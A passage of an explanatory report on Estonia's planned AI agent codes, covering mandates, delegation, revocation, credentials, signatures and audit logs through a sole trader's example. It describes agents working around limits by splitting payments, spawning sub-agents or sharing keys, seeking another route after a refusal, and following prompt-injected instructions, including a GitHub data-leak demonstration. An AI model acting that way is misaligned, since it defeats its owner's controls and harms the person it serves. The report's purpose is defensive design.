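| Scope: payments | Prepare, up to €500 each |
| When it applies | 1 February to 30 April |

Anything the table leaves out is forbidden. On 20 March Mari decides to change to another agent and withdraws the mandate. Four of the agent's requests show how it works:

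| Date | Request | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 3 March | Prepare a €320 payment to a timber supplier | The bank saves the payment for Mari to approve |
| 5 March | Prepare a €740 payment for a saw | The bank refuses, because the amount is over the limit |
| 10 March | Submit the tax declaration | The tax board refuses, because the scope covers only drafting |
| 21 March | Read a new invoice | The invoicing service refuses, because Mari has withdrawn the mandate |

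The agent could get around the refusal on 5 March by splitting the €740 into two payments of €370, which the bank would accept. To prevent this, Mari would also need to limit the agent's total spending. With a limit of €500 a month, the timber payment would leave €180, and the bank would refuse both halves.

The refusal on 10 March works only if the tax board treats drafting and submitting as separate permissions. The mandate also involves three service providers, and each has to enforce its own part. In Pääsuke, Mari would have to pick a role from each of them, and she could set her €500 limit only if the bank had defined a role with a limit. Private companies can join Pääsuke, but a bank doesn't have to replace its own menu with it.

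An accountant has no power over Mari's affairs until Mari gives her a mandate. But the agent code belongs to Mari, who already has every power over her own affairs, so a service provider could mistake the code for a second login with all her rights. The agent's mandate protects her only if an agent code without a mandate gives no access.

### The June examples and the bill

Mari's mandate uses all four of the limits that the Estonian Government gave as examples in June: viewing only, preparing documents, drawing up payments and staying under a set sum. None of these limits is new, since Estonian banks already offer the human users of a company account view-only access, the right to prepare payments, and payment limits, and the tax board's menu controls who may work on a company's filings.

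Press accounts of the bill mention a registered code linked to a person, but none of the four limits. Деловые ведомости reports control over agents' actions as one of the aims, but the mandates that could achieve it are still only an intention.

The government may be planning to add such limits by other means. RIA distinguishes an AI identity initiative, which covers how users grant authority to agents, from its own Reason Reserve project, which covers how services verify that authority. Service providers could also act on their own. Once agent codes exist, a bank could let customers enter one in the menu it already has for employees, and the tax board could do the same with its permissions. This would probably be the quickest way to get useful limits without a new central system. But each institution would then decide for itself what an agent may do, and customers would again have to manage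 permissions in five separate menus.

### Withdrawal

If Mari had lent the agent her login, she would have had to change her own PINs to dismiss it on 20 March. The *Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, an early draft by Bucci, Caballero and colleagues for the Decentralized Identity Foundation, calls this kind of sharing impersonation and compares it to a nightclub that admits each member by a secret code. A member who tells a friend the code cannot later shut the friend out without changing it, and the club cannot tell which of them came in. With delegation, the owner can withdraw each grant separately, and the records show who used it.

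By that standard, one agent code per person is a problem. Suppose Mari also has an AI agent for travel that uses the same code. If the mandate is attached only to the code, the travel agent can also prepare payments from her business account, and withdrawing the mandate to stop one agent stops both. In August, Ilves described an arrangement in which the agents behind a code have their own delegated powers. That would avoid the problem only if service providers could tell the agents apart.

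How quickly a withdrawal takes effect depends on when service providers check the mandate. If the bank checks it at every request, the agent loses access at once. If the bank checks only at login, an agent that logged in at 9:55 can keep preparing payments until its session ends, even if Mari withdraws the mandate at 10:00. Checking every request is clearly better for payments, but a delay of a few minutes matters less when the agent is only reading old invoices.

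An end date is a useful backup because people may forget to withdraw a mandate. Mari might stop using the agent in April and forget the mandate, but it would still end on the 30th. Bucci and colleagues add that service providers can delete the record of a withdrawn mandate once its end date has passed. The date should be late enough for the agent to finish its work and early enough to limit the damage if something goes wrong.

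Ratnik and colleagues think RIA itself may remove a mandate only if it can fully establish a ground that ends the mandate automatically, such as the end date passing or the user withdrawing it. If RIA learned that a popular bookkeeping agent was leaking its users' data, it could warn them, but on this reading it could not cancel thousands of mandates on its own judgment. The government may want to give a public authority that emergency power before agents become common.

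A withdrawal also applies only to future actions. It doesn't delete the copies of Mari's invoices that the agent has already made, and a payment prepared on 19 March will stay at the bank unless she or the bank deletes it. Even view-only access can therefore cause harm that can't be reversed, such as a leaked customer list.

### A mandate that the agent carries

Pääsuke keeps the mandate in a database, where the service provider looks it up. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes instead that the agent carry proof of its mandate. The proposal extends OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, two widely used standards for logging in to websites and for letting one app use another, as when a scheduling app reads someone's calendar.

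The proposal uses three tokens, which are small data files that a service can check for tampering:

- The user identity token identifies Mari.
- The agent identity token identifies the software and describes its properties.
- The delegation token binds the other two together and contains the permissions Mari has granted, along with their limits.

When the agent asks the bank to prepare the timber payment, the bank checks that the tokens are genuine and that the delegation token refers to this user and this agent. Tying the token to both prevents another agent from combining Mari's identity with a mandate she never gave it. The bank then compares the request with the permissions. South and colleagues want a service to be able to verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific person, and that this person has permitted the action.

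In the Estonian plan, the eID corresponds to the user token, and Pääsuke's records serve many of the functions of the delegation token. Nothing clearly corresponds to the agent token, because the agent code identifies the owner but not the software. With South and colleagues' design, the bank could tell Mari's bookkeeping agent from her travel agent. They suggest separate credentials for separate contexts, such as work and private life, so that a service can refuse an agent that uses information from work documents to fill in a personal form. The drawback of the design is that someone has to decide after every change of model whether the agent needs a new token.

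Tokens also suit services outside Estonia better. South and colleagues use nearly the same example as Vahtras, an agent that books a flight. If the user gives the agent credit card details and a budget in the conversation, the only safeguard is the agent's reliability. South and colleagues would instead give the agent a token to buy from a particular booking service that already stores the card and can enforce a spending limit. An airline could check such a token without access to any Estonian database, provided it accepted the issuer.

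Withdrawal, however, is easier with a database. Once Mari deletes an entry, the next lookup finds nothing. A token she has already given the agent remains genuine, so the bank must either check a list of withdrawn tokens or accept only tokens that expire quickly. Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026), an industry guide for organisations that run agents, favours short-lived credentials that cover a single task. Estonia could combine the two methods by keeping Mari's mandate in a database and issuing her agent tokens that each last a few minutes.

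South and colleagues also outline how to turn ordinary language into access rules. Mari could write "prepare my small bills, but leave the big ones to me", and software would translate this into a list of permitted actions and a maximum amount. Writing this would be much easier than choosing among 191 permissions, but she would have to check the translation, since the software might take "small" to mean €2,000.

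### Sub-agents

A bookkeeping agent may hand parts of its work to other agents. One sub-agent might read a year's invoices while another looks for missing receipts. Each needs some authority, and Mari will not want to write a mandate for a program that runs for ten seconds. The bookkeeping agent therefore has to be able to pass on some of its own powers:

| | Invoices | Tax declaration | Payments |
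|---|---|---|---|
| Mari | Everything | Everything | Prepare and approve any amount |
| Bookkeeping agent | Read | Read and draft | Prepare, up to €500 each |
| Invoice sub-agent | Read those from March | Nothing | Nothing |

The authority in each row must fall within the authority in the row above it. Otherwise, the bookkeeping agent could escape its own limit by creating a sub-agent with a limit of €5,000 and asking it to prepare the €740 payment. The Coalition for Secure AI sets an absolute rule that nobody may pass on more authority than they have, and recommends narrowing the scope at each step. A sub-agent that only reads March invoices doesn't need the power to prepare payments, and if it lacks that power, a malicious instruction in one of those invoices can't make it prepare one.

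To apply the rule, a service provider must check the whole chain. If the bookkeeping agent has mistakenly given a sub-agent a limit of €1,000, the bank should apply the lowest limit above it, which is €500. It should also count totals against Mari's mandate rather than against each sub-agent. Otherwise an agent with a monthly limit of €500 could start five sub-agents, give each the full €500, and prepare €2,500 in payments without any of them exceeding its limit.

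When Mari withdraws the bookkeeping agent's mandate, every sub-agent's authority should end with it. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends this, as well as a maximum length for delegation chains. This is more practical with tokens than with Pääsuke, where passing on a role requires a new entry for a known recipient. If all the agents used Mari's single agent code, the bank could not see the chain.

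Bucci and colleagues argue that forbidding agents to delegate makes systems less secure, because people and software get round such bans. If Mari forbade her agent to delegate, it could still share its secret key with a sub-agent, which would expose all its powers, or forward the sub-agent's requests as if they were its own. Either way, the records would no longer show who did what. This is a good reason to offer a safe way to delegate. A ban still seems sensible for some powers, such as approving payments, because Mari loses little if no sub-agent can use them.

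Setting the right limits on each agent does not always limit what several agents can do together. The Coalition for Secure AI warns that two agents can pass data between them to do something neither could do alone. For example, if one agent is allowed to read Mari's customer list but not send email, and another is allowed to send email but not read the list, the first could pass the list to the second, which could email it to a stranger.

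### Bad choices within the scope

A mandate limits what an agent can do, but it does not make the agent choose well among the permitted actions. Suppose a fraudster sends Mari an invoice for €480 with a hidden instruction to pay it at once. If the agent prepares the payment, the bank finds a valid mandate, a permitted action and an amount under the limit. The agent might also claim a tax deduction Mari isn't entitled to, and the tax board would save the draft because she authorised the agent to draft.

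Bucci and colleagues give the example of an agent that pays bills the day before they are due. It needs permission to move money, which could also let it put the money into a risky investment. They also point out that it is hard to know in advance which permissions an agent will need, because it works out how to do a task while doing it. Narrowing its mandate leaves less room for bad choices but may stop it halfway through a task.

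Telling the agent what to avoid is not enough. Bucci and colleagues want other software to enforce the rules regardless of what the agent decides because, they say, agents interpret instructions loosely, particularly restrictions. South and colleagues add that a limit that exists only in the user's instructions never reaches the service the agent is dealing with. If Mari only tells her agent not to spend more than €500, the bank has no reason to refuse a €740 payment.

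Enforced limits can at least reduce the damage. If the agent could make payments itself, a limit of €500 per payment would still let it empty the account in small steps, but a total limit of €500 a month would cap each month's loss at that amount. Mari could also restrict payments to suppliers she has paid before, which would stop the fraudster's invoice unless he had taken over a known supplier's account. Arne Ansper of Cybernetica warned, according to Daily Baltic, that giving broad authority to an agent with weaker security than the eID could lower the overall level of security.

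Mari can also keep the decisive steps for herself. Under her current mandate, the agent prepares payments and drafts the declaration, but only she can approve the payments and submit the declaration to the tax board. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends human approval or additional checks for actions that have a large effect or cannot be undone.

This works only as long as the user pays attention. Bucci and colleagues describe a user who starts out suspicious and gives an agent few permissions. The agent keeps asking for more, and the user nearly always agrees, soon clicking OK without thinking. The user eventually grants broad permissions to stop the interruptions, and is satisfied until they find their bank account empty. Bucci and colleagues propose asking for approval only for steps that the user has chosen beforehand or that are particularly risky.

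Mari might let the agent pay the electricity company €60 a month without asking, but approve every payment to a new recipient herself. The approval screen should show her what has changed, such as a supplier's new account number, because an invoice with the right name and amount but the wrong account is easy to miss in a list of twenty payments.

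## How an agent would prove that it is the registered one

The bank in Mari's example refused the €740 payment because it recognised her bookkeeping agent and looked up its mandate. The bank would first have to check that the program sending the request was her agent. The agent code isn't enough to prove this, since anyone can copy it. If the bank accepted the code alone, a stranger's program could read Mari's account and prepare payments in her name.

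The missing step is authentication, in which one party checks an identity that another claims. According to RIA, authentication usually relies on a piece of information such as a password, an object such as a smart card, a physical feature, or a location. Software has no physical features, and a network address proves little when the server is rented and may have another customer next week. An agent therefore has to prove its identity with a secret.

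The simplest secret is a password, but the agent has to send it to the service at every login, and anyone who intercepts it can use it. With a secret key, the agent sends only signatures. Kalyanasundaram's *Identity and Access Management for AI Agents*, a paper for an April 2026 workshop, accepts shared passwords only for low-risk agents in controlled environments and recommends keys for more sensitive work. Kalyanasundaram works for WSO2, which sells identity software, but the advice is standard among security engineers.

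### Where the eID login fails for software

Estonians already log in with secret keys, so the obvious idea is to give the agent something like an ID card. Some steps of the login carry over to software and others do not:

| Step | Mari with her ID card | Her agent on a rented server |
|---|---|---|
| The service sends a fresh random value | The card receives it | Works the same way |
| The user enters a PIN | Mari types it, and the card locks after three wrong attempts | Nobody is there to type it |
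| The secret key signs the value | The key never leaves the chip | The key is often an ordinary file |
| The service checks the certificate | It contains Mari's name and personal code | Works if someone issues a certificate with the agent code |

The random value stops a thief from recording yesterday's answer and sending it again today. It protects software as well as it protects people.

The PIN is harder to replace. It protects Mari because she memorizes it and keeps the key on her card, so a thief needs both. If she stores a PIN next to the key on the server so that the agent can work at night, one break-in is enough to steal both.

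The other difficulty is that an intruder can copy the agent's key file and leave the original in place, so the agent carries on working as usual and the theft may go unnoticed. Mari will probably notice within a day or two if her card is gone, and can then cancel its certificates. The company that rents out the server may also be able to read the key file, as may anyone who gets hold of a backup.

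Many people will not choose the server, because their agent runs on the computers of the company that sells it. That company could hold keys for thousands of Estonians, which would make it a much better target for attackers than any one person.

### Cybernetica's objection

The best-known critic of the draft on this point is Cybernetica, the company that sent the ministries 11 pages of comments. It helped develop X-Road and invented the split-key method behind Smart-ID. It also maintains the lexicon that RIA uses for most of the definitions in its eID overview. *Krüptoalgoritmid ning nende tugi teekides ja infosüsteemides* (Ansper, Pankova and colleagues, 2026), a 121-page Cybernetica report from August on RIA's website, covers cryptographic algorithms and how well software supports them. Its first author, Arne Ansper, is the development manager who told the public broadcaster ERR why the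 company objected to the draft.

According to Daily Baltic, Cybernetica considered the draft incomplete, contradictory, potentially dangerous and inadequately prepared by the government. The last criticism is easy to believe, since Äripäev's *Vahtras tahab AI-agentide eelnõuga kiiresti edasi liikuda, kriitikud tõmbavad pidurit* (2026) reports that the consultation lasted 12 days and that practitioners, state bodies and lawyers had all criticised the draft.

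Ansper mainly argued that registering an agent does not make it secure. The agent would also need authentication and signing comparable in strength to those of the ID card, Mobile-ID or Smart-ID. He was particularly worried about users who give broad authority to an agent with weaker protection.

A criminal can choose which login to attack. Suppose, with invented figures, that the chance of someone stealing Mari's card and PIN in a given year is 1 in 100,000, and the chance of someone stealing her agent's key is 1 in 1,000. If either one opens her whole account, the combined risk is about 1 in 990 a year. Adding the agent makes a break-in about a hundred times more likely, even though her ID card is as secure as before.

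A stolen key would do much less harm if it opened only part of the account. A thief who stole the key of an agent that may only read invoices would learn Mari's customers and prices but could not send her money anywhere. If Mari already gives an agent her PINs, a separate key with a narrow mandate would be an improvement even if it were fairly easy to steal. Ansper's warning applies most to people who don't use an agent now and would start because the state had made it official.

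Cybernetica has a commercial interest here, since requiring agents to have credentials as strong as Smart-ID would create demand for technology like its own. But whatever the company's motives, the core of the objection follows from the difference between an identifier and a credential, a distinction on which the whole Estonian system relies.

Vahtras replied that the code was only a way to tell people and machines apart and did not give the agent an identity. This reasonably addresses fears of legal rights for robots, but it doesn't answer Ansper. Even if the code stands for a second identity of Mari's, the bank still has to find out whether Mari chose the program using it. A label that anyone can attach would not reliably distinguish her from machines either, because someone could leave it off a program meant to pass for a human.

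The idea still included proof of identity in August, when Ilves wrote that a person's software could "authenticate as and act through" the linked machine identity. The Estonian Government had also promised in June that others would be able to verify an agent's actions, which they could not do with a number alone.

It is unclear whether the approved bill meets Cybernetica's objection. Press accounts of the bill don't mention a requirement for a credential. Such a requirement would fit the stated aim of secure actions, which Äripäev's *Valitsus kiitis heaks kriitikat pälvinud AI-agentide agendikoodi loomise* (2026) also reports. The ministry could put it in the bill or in a later regulation.

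### A key for each agent

Estonia could add a credential with technology it already has. In one possible design, the agent's software would create a key pair on its server. Mari would log in to the register with her eID, enter the public key beside her agent code, and confirm the entry with her signing PIN. The register would then issue a certificate linking the key to the code. When the agent contacted the bank, it would sign the bank's random value, and the bank would check the certificate and look up the mandate.

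This design would also let one person use several agents despite the limit of one code per person. Mari could register one key for her bookkeeping agent and another for her travel agent, both under the same code. The bank could tell the agents apart by their certificates, and she could cancel one certificate without affecting the other. If she switched to a different bookkeeping agent, she would register a new key and keep her code.

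A valid signature would still prove only that the sender has the key. It wouldn't show that the software hasn't changed since Mari registered it, or that the key has never left the server. Some systems for identifying programs inside companies also check what software is running before they issue it a key. Kalyanasundaram considers this a good foundation for agents but notes that it is better at identifying a service than at showing on whose behalf the service acts. The agent code provides the link to the owner that those systems lack.

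Someone also has to keep track of all the keys. Kalyanasundaram cites an industry report that found that companies had about 144 machine identities for every human one, and that most of the machine identities had more privileges than they needed. The figure covers all automated accounts, not just AI agents, and is weak evidence about private households. But it's a good reason to give keys an expiry date, as with mandates.

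### Protecting the key

One way to stop someone from copying the key is to keep it in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that signs data on request but never releases its keys. Large cloud companies rent access to such devices, so an agent on a rented server could use one.

The bank would then need to know that the key is in such a device, because signatures look the same wherever the key is kept. The EU's digital identity wallet, a phone app for proving one's identity, raises the same problem. RIA's *Digikukru I etapi analüüs* (2024), a study for the Estonian wallet, explains that the wallet's provider signs a statement that specialised hardware protects the key. The authority that issues the person's identity data can require this statement before issuing the data.

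For agents, the statement would probably have to come from the company that runs the agent or its cloud provider. Estonia would have to decide which foreign companies' statements to trust and who would inspect them. A strict rule would exclude most agents that people use, including any that run on an owner's laptop that lacks a suitable chip.

Even hardware that passes inspection can't stop an intruder who controls the server from asking the device to sign things, just as the agent does. The intruder can't copy the key, so the misuse ends when the break-in does. That is a real improvement, but an intruder could still make many payments in an hour.

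Another approach is to give the agent a credential that expires quickly. Mari logs in with her ID card, and the bank gives her agent a credential that works for 15 minutes. Someone who steals it at minute ten has five minutes to use it. If the bank also ties the credential to a key on the agent's server, a thief who copies only the credential can't use it.

This works well while Mari is at her desk, but an agent that checks her account every hour needs 24 such credentials a day, and she will be asleep for some of those logins. The usual remedy is to give the agent a second, longer-lasting secret for fetching new credentials, but that secret is then worth stealing. Kalyanasundaram suggests keeping it in a separate vault that gives the agent only fresh, narrow credentials. The vault would be easier to guard than the agent because the agent reads text from strangers. It would still need some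 way to recognise the agent.

Mari could instead sign each important step herself. An existing standard, Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication, supports this, and Kalyanasundaram recommends it for agents that work without a browser. The agent prepares the tax declaration, the service sends a request to Mari's phone, and she could approve it there with Mobile-ID or Smart-ID and her signing PIN. The signature would be her own, so the law wouldn't need to change, and the agent would never hold a key that could sign for her.

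The drawback is that Mari has to know what she is signing. Her phone signs a hash of the declaration, a short string of characters calculated from the file. The hash changes completely if a single digit in the file changes, but nobody can tell from it what the file says. If the agent shows Mari one declaration and sends the hash of another, her phone will sign the wrong one without warning her. The tax board should therefore show her the declaration on its own page, outside the agent's control, before it asks for her PIN.

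A mixture of methods is probably the sensible arrangement. An agent's own key, with a short-lived credential, is enough for routine work, and the owner's signature can protect the decisive steps that Mari already keeps for herself. This would partly satisfy Ansper, because the steps that commit the owner would keep the eID's level of protection, but the agent could not do everything overnight by itself.

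### Assurance levels

When Ansper asks for a level comparable to the ID card, he is referring to the assurance levels in eIDAS, the EU regulation on electronic identification and signatures. It rates credentials as low, substantial or high, based on how carefully the issuer checked the person's identity and how hard the credential is to misuse.

At the low level, one factor such as a password is enough. The substantial level requires two factors of different kinds, typically something the user has and something the user knows, and the proof must change with every login. At the high level, the credential must also resist copying and tampering by highly capable attackers, and its owner must be able to protect it reliably against use by others. Estonia has registered its ID card and Mobile-ID with the EU at the high level.

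An agent with its key in a file would have trouble getting past the low level. Adding a stored PIN would not meaningfully raise it to substantial, because both secrets would be things the server has. A key in good hardware could be as hard to copy as the ID card. But the last condition for the high level fits an unattended agent badly, because the agent's credential is meant to be used by something other than its owner.

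The levels were designed for credentials that identify people and organisations, not software. CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, says that the EU's digital rules also assume that identities belong to people or organisations, and that this assumption is becoming harder to maintain. It wants the EU to start work on a separate identity infrastructure for AI agents.

Estonia doesn't have to wait for that. The EU levels mainly determine which credentials member states must accept from one another, so Estonia could write its own standard for agents that use Estonian services. Kalyanasundaram argues that the strength of an agent's credential should depend on how sensitive its task is. This seems better than requiring the ID card's level for everything, since someone who wants software to check the due date of a library book shouldn't need a hardware security module. But Ansper's standard is the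 right one for an agent with broad powers.

### Signatures and seals

Ansper also wants agents to be able to sign. RIA points out that Estonian, unlike English, distinguishes between signing as a technical process and signing as a legally significant act. Software can do the first. An agent can use its own key to sign every draft it saves, and anyone can later check that the draft was signed with that key and has not changed since.

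An AI agent cannot make a qualified electronic signature of its own, because EU law defines a signatory as a natural person. Only this kind of signature automatically has the same legal effect as a handwritten one. The signatory must also be able, with a high level of confidence, to keep the signing key under their sole control. If Mari's agent had a copy of her key, its signatures might pass an automated check as qualified, but a lawyer could dispute that the key was still under her sole control.

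Organisations can instead use an electronic seal, which shows that a document came from a particular organisation and that nobody has altered it. The law requires the organisation to control the key, but not to have sole control, and companies already let software seal invoices and certificates in bulk. A seal would therefore suit a company's agent quite well.

But the scheme is to start with individuals, and under EU law only legal persons can have seals. Mari is a sole trader, not a legal person, so she can't get one. The company that sells her the agent could seal its output, but this would only show that the document came from the company's systems, not that Mari agreed to it. The scheme's first stage therefore covers the users for whom neither instrument works.

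Many online actions don't require a qualified signature. EU law forbids courts to reject an electronic signature merely because it isn't a qualified one, so an agent's technical signature could still serve as evidence. Where the law requires a handwritten signature or its equivalent, Mari will have to enter her own PIN.

### A genuine agent with false instructions

All of these measures protect against a stranger who pretends to be Mari's agent, but not against one who gives instructions to the real agent. In an attack called prompt injection, the attacker puts instructions into text that the agent will read, such as an email, a web page or an invoice, and the agent follows them as if they came from its user.

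This is possible because a language model receives Mari's request, the supplier's invoice and the developer's rules in a single stream of text. It has to work out from the wording and labels which parts are instructions and which are only material to read. Developers train models to ignore instructions in such material, which helps, but no rule inside the model strictly separates instructions from material. An ordinary accounting program doesn't have this weakness because it always treats the text of an invoice as data.

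Kalyanasundaram describes how security researchers demonstrated the attack in May 2025 on GitHub, a site where programmers store code. The researchers wrote a malicious issue, which is a public report of a problem with a project. An AI assistant with access to the user's GitHub account read the issue, followed the instructions in it, and leaked the user's private projects. A single demonstration isn't enough to tell how often such attacks succeed, but the attacker in this one needed neither a password nor a key.

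Kalyanasundaram blames the leak on the lack of an identity and permission boundary around the agent. The point about permissions is convincing, since an assistant that could open only the public project would have had nothing private to leak. The point about identity is less convincing, because the assistant really was the user's and could have presented any credential GitHub required.

In Estonia too, if a hidden instruction made Mari's agent change a tax deduction, the request would still carry a correct signature and a valid mandate. Strong authentication might make the error harder to notice, because officials have good reason to trust a request that passes every check.

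Kalyanasundaram also cites the programmer Simon Willison, who calls the dangerous combination a "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted instructions and a channel for sending data out. Mari's bookkeeping agent has the first once it can read her invoices, and the second once a supplier can write to her. Her mandates can restrict what it sends through the bank or the tax board, but they can't stop it from visiting a web page or sending an email, because those actions don't pass through a service that checks Estonian mandates.

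An attacker can also reach an agent through the outside tools it uses. Many agents connect to these tools through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for which thousands of people have published unverified tools. According to Kalyanasundaram, the first openly malicious package of this kind sent out its users' data for two weeks before anyone noticed. An agent with a malicious tool would still pass the bank's login.

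The owner's own signature is the best remaining defence for important actions, provided that the owner doesn't rely on the agent's summary of what is being signed. The hidden instruction that changed Mari's deduction may also have shaped the summary she reads before entering her PIN. The tax board's own page would show her the changed deduction, and she would have a fair chance of noticing it.

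## What a public service would check and record

After Mari's agent proves that it is the registered one, the tax board still has to decide whether to carry out its request and what to record. RIA is working on both questions in its Reason Reserve project (Aruait in Estonian), which runs from May 2026 to April 2028. The project has a budget of €1 million from the Government Office's Public Sector Innovation Fund, with EU co-funding. RIA held the launch event on 12 June, five days before the Eesti.ai board announced the AI ID codes.

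RIA divides the project into four areas of work:

- **Identification and authority:** how a service provider can establish whom an agent represents and what it may do.
- **Trust:** what services need to know about agents and the people or organisations responsible for them, and how to share and verify that information.
- **Common requirements:** which technical standards to use, and what Estonia has to add to them.
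- **A pilot:** a test of one complete service process, including permission checks and evidence of what the agent did.

RIA gives a permit application as an example but doesn't say which service the pilot will involve. A million euros over two years can pay for analysis, common rules and a trial, but not for rebuilding hundreds of state systems. The 2026 supplementary state budget gives the Eesti.ai projects €10.98 million, according to the Riigikogu's summary of the sitting that passed it. That money also has to cover AI training for the public.

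Reason Reserve's checks have to fit the way users will grant authority, which the separate AI identity initiative at eesti.ai covers. If the initiative let Mari set a limit of €500 a month, but a service could only read "may prepare payments", her limit would not reach the service. RIA says the two initiatives inform each other, but it won't settle the detailed architecture until it has done its analysis and testing.

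The agent code bill adds a register of codes, which could open before Reason Reserve ends. If it does, services would receive codes before they had common rules for handling them, and each might make up its own. RIA lists fragmented systems among the risks it wants to avoid.

### One request, step by step

Suppose that on 9 March Mari's agent asks the tax board to enter a €240 deduction for a training course in her income tax declaration. A complete check would have six steps:

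1. **Identify the agent.** The agent signs a random value with its key, and the board checks the certificate.
2. **Find the principal.** The board looks up the agent code in the register and finds Mari's personal code.
3. **Check the mandate.** The board confirms that Mari has given this agent a mandate for her declaration, and that it is valid on 9 March.
4. **Separate reading, acting and signing.** Entering a deduction changes a draft, so permission to read would not be enough. Nobody has to sign a draft.
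5. **Carry out or refuse.** Mari's mandate covers drafting, so the board saves the deduction.
6. **Write the log.** The board records the request and the result.

RIA particularly emphasizes the fourth step. It wants services to treat access to information, actions, and approvals or signatures as three separate things. For example, permission to look up a building permit should not let an agent change the application. An agent that may complete the application still can't decide whether the law requires the owner to sign.

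Most of these steps already work for people. The table compares the agent with the accountant from earlier examples, who files under her own identity:

| Step | The accountant today | The agent |
|---|---|---|
| Identify | She logs in with her own eID | Needs a credential that services accept; Reason Reserve will work on the check |
| Find the principal | She chooses the client she is working for | The bill would create a register linking the code to its owner |
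| Check the mandate | The board looks at its own list of permissions | Planned: one initiative covers granting, the other checking |
| Separate reading, acting and signing | The board has separate permissions | Reason Reserve will work out rules for agents |
| Carry out or refuse | Works | Could use the same software once the earlier steps work |
| Write the log | The log names her | The log needs a place for the agent code |

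The third step has a legal complication at the tax board, which keeps its own permissions because tax data is secret. A draft law from July would let the board share such data with the state's central mandate system. The explanatory memorandum, *Avaliku teabe seaduse ja teiste seaduste muutmise seaduse eelnõu seletuskiri* (Sepp, Aas and colleagues, 2026), calls the change technical and says it should make it easier for companies to manage who represents them. People like Mari could also eventually see their tax mandates next to their others. The draft builds on the mandate database that the Riigikogu voted for in February, which is now part of the Public Information Act.

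The fifth step needs more care with software than with people. On 10 March Mari's agent tries to submit the declaration, and the board refuses. An accountant who sees "access denied" will phone her client, but an agent may look for another way to finish the job, such as a browser window in which Mari is still logged in. The board should give a specific reason, for example that the mandate covers drafting but only the owner may submit. The agent can then pass the task back to Mari.

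The board should also log the requests it refuses. Forty refusals at three in the morning would be one of the few signs that someone has stolen the agent's key, or that the agent is following a stranger's instructions.

### What a log could show

Global Government Forum's *Estonia set to be first country to create digital identities* (2026) reported that the plan would enable the government to "track decisions made by artificial intelligence systems". The government had promised only that others could verify and audit agents' actions. The article's next paragraph, on tracing and verifying what agents do for people and organisations, is closer to that promise.

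A log records actions, and a good one would record them in detail. The entry for Mari's deduction might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| When | 9 March, 14:02:11 |
| Who | Mari's agent code, with the key of her bookkeeping agent |
| For whom | Mari's personal code |
| What | Training costs changed from €0 to €240 |
| Under which authority | Mandate of 1 February: read and draft |
| Result | Saved as a draft |

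An official could tell from this entry that Mari did not type the figure herself and that the agent stayed within its mandate. The board could use the old value to undo the change. If the log left out the mandate, nobody could tell in June whether the agent was allowed to make the change in March, because Mari might have edited or withdrawn the mandate since then.

The entry does not show why the agent chose €240. The agent may have found a valid receipt, misread the date on a receipt from last year, or followed a hidden instruction in an email. The tax board would receive and log the same request in each case.

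The board could require agents to give a reason with each change, but a copy of the receipt would be more useful because an official can check it against the declaration. The model that made the mistake would also write the reason, and language models can produce a plausible explanation that leaves out what influenced them.

The company that runs the agent may have much better evidence, such as Mari's instructions, the documents the agent opened and the steps it took. An investigator would need to match these records with the tax board's. For example, the board could give each request a reference number for the company to store with its own records. Estonia can require the tax board to do this, but a foreign AI company may delete its records after a month or refuse to hand them over.

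The word "track" also suggests that the state could follow an agent from one service to another. The register in the bill would connect codes with people, and press accounts of it mention no central record of what agents do. The tax board and Mari's bank would each have their own log. The state would have to combine the logs to follow her agent everywhere, which would give officials a detailed picture of her affairs. For most purposes, it is better to keep the logs separate and let investigators ask for the entries they need.

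Separate logs only work if each system keeps one. Authorities use Estonia's enforcement register to send banks queries about people's accounts. According to the explanatory memorandum to a bill on the subject, *Täitemenetluse seadustiku ning tsiviilkohtumenetluse seadustiku ja täitemenetluse seadustiku rakendamise seaduse muutmise seaduse eelnõu seletuskiri*, the register passed these queries on without storing their content, so people could not see who had asked about them. If Estonia builds a shared gateway for agents, it could easily leave a similar gap, with the gateway recording only that a request went to the tax board and the tax board recording only that it came from the gateway.

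### Decisions by the state's own software

Decisions that authorities make about people are a separate matter, although some readers will take "decisions made by artificial intelligence systems" to mean these. Mari's agent acts for Mari, whereas software that calculates her tax and issues the notice acts for the tax board. An agent code linked to a private person does not apply to that software.

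A separate bill, number 866 SE, covers decisions that an authority issues without an official's direct involvement. It would amend the Administrative Procedure Act and the Public Information Act. The software that makes these decisions need not use AI and could, for example, apply a fixed tax rate.

The main dispute was over how much judgment to leave to software. According to the minutes of the Riigikogu's constitutional committee (2026) for 4 June, the bill originally required another law to specifically allow automation when the law gives the authority discretion, such as a choice between a warning and a fine, or uses an undefined term, such as "good reason".

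Illimar Pärnamägi of the Ministry of Justice and Digital Affairs told the committee that the second restriction went too far, because such terms could block automation even where it was possible. The committee dropped that restriction by six votes to none, with one abstention, and kept the one on discretion. It rejected a proposal from the opposition party Isamaa to ban automated procedure in both situations.

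The bill also gives people the right to personal contact with someone acting for the authority and the right to be heard, and the authority must tell them about both rights. If Mari's agent applies for a permit and the authority's program rejects the application, the notice about her right to speak to an official may go to the agent. The agent could treat the notice as routine text and leave it out of its summary, so Mari would not know that she could object. The authority should send such notices to her as well.

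The committee spent much of the meeting on electronic seals. The Supreme Court wanted the bill to require a seal on automated decisions. Pärnamägi replied that a decision, such as a motor vehicle tax notice, first exists as data in a database, and that the system adds the seal when someone downloads it as a document. The committee's chair, Ando Kiviberg, pointed out that the seal might not show when the authority made the decision. Erik Janson answered that the database's security measures can protect its records and make changes traceable.

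A log of agents' actions raises the same problem, because it is also data in the authority's database. If Mari says her agent never entered the €240, she has to trust a record that the tax board's administrators might be able to change. The usual remedy is to include in each entry a hash of the previous one. Anyone who altered the 9 March entry would then have to recalculate every later hash. If the board also sent the latest hash to an outside body each evening, the altered log would no longer match the hashes held there.

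In February the University of Tartu's law faculty also criticised the bill, writing in *Arvamus eelnõule "Haldusmenetluse seaduse ja avaliku teabe seaduse muutmise seadus"* (2026) that the explanatory memorandum had paid too little attention to its effects on fundamental rights. An earlier bill on the subject, 634 SE, lapsed with the previous parliament. The committee's 4 June meeting was to prepare 866 SE for its second reading, and it is unclear whether the Riigikogu has since passed it.

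### The Data Tracker

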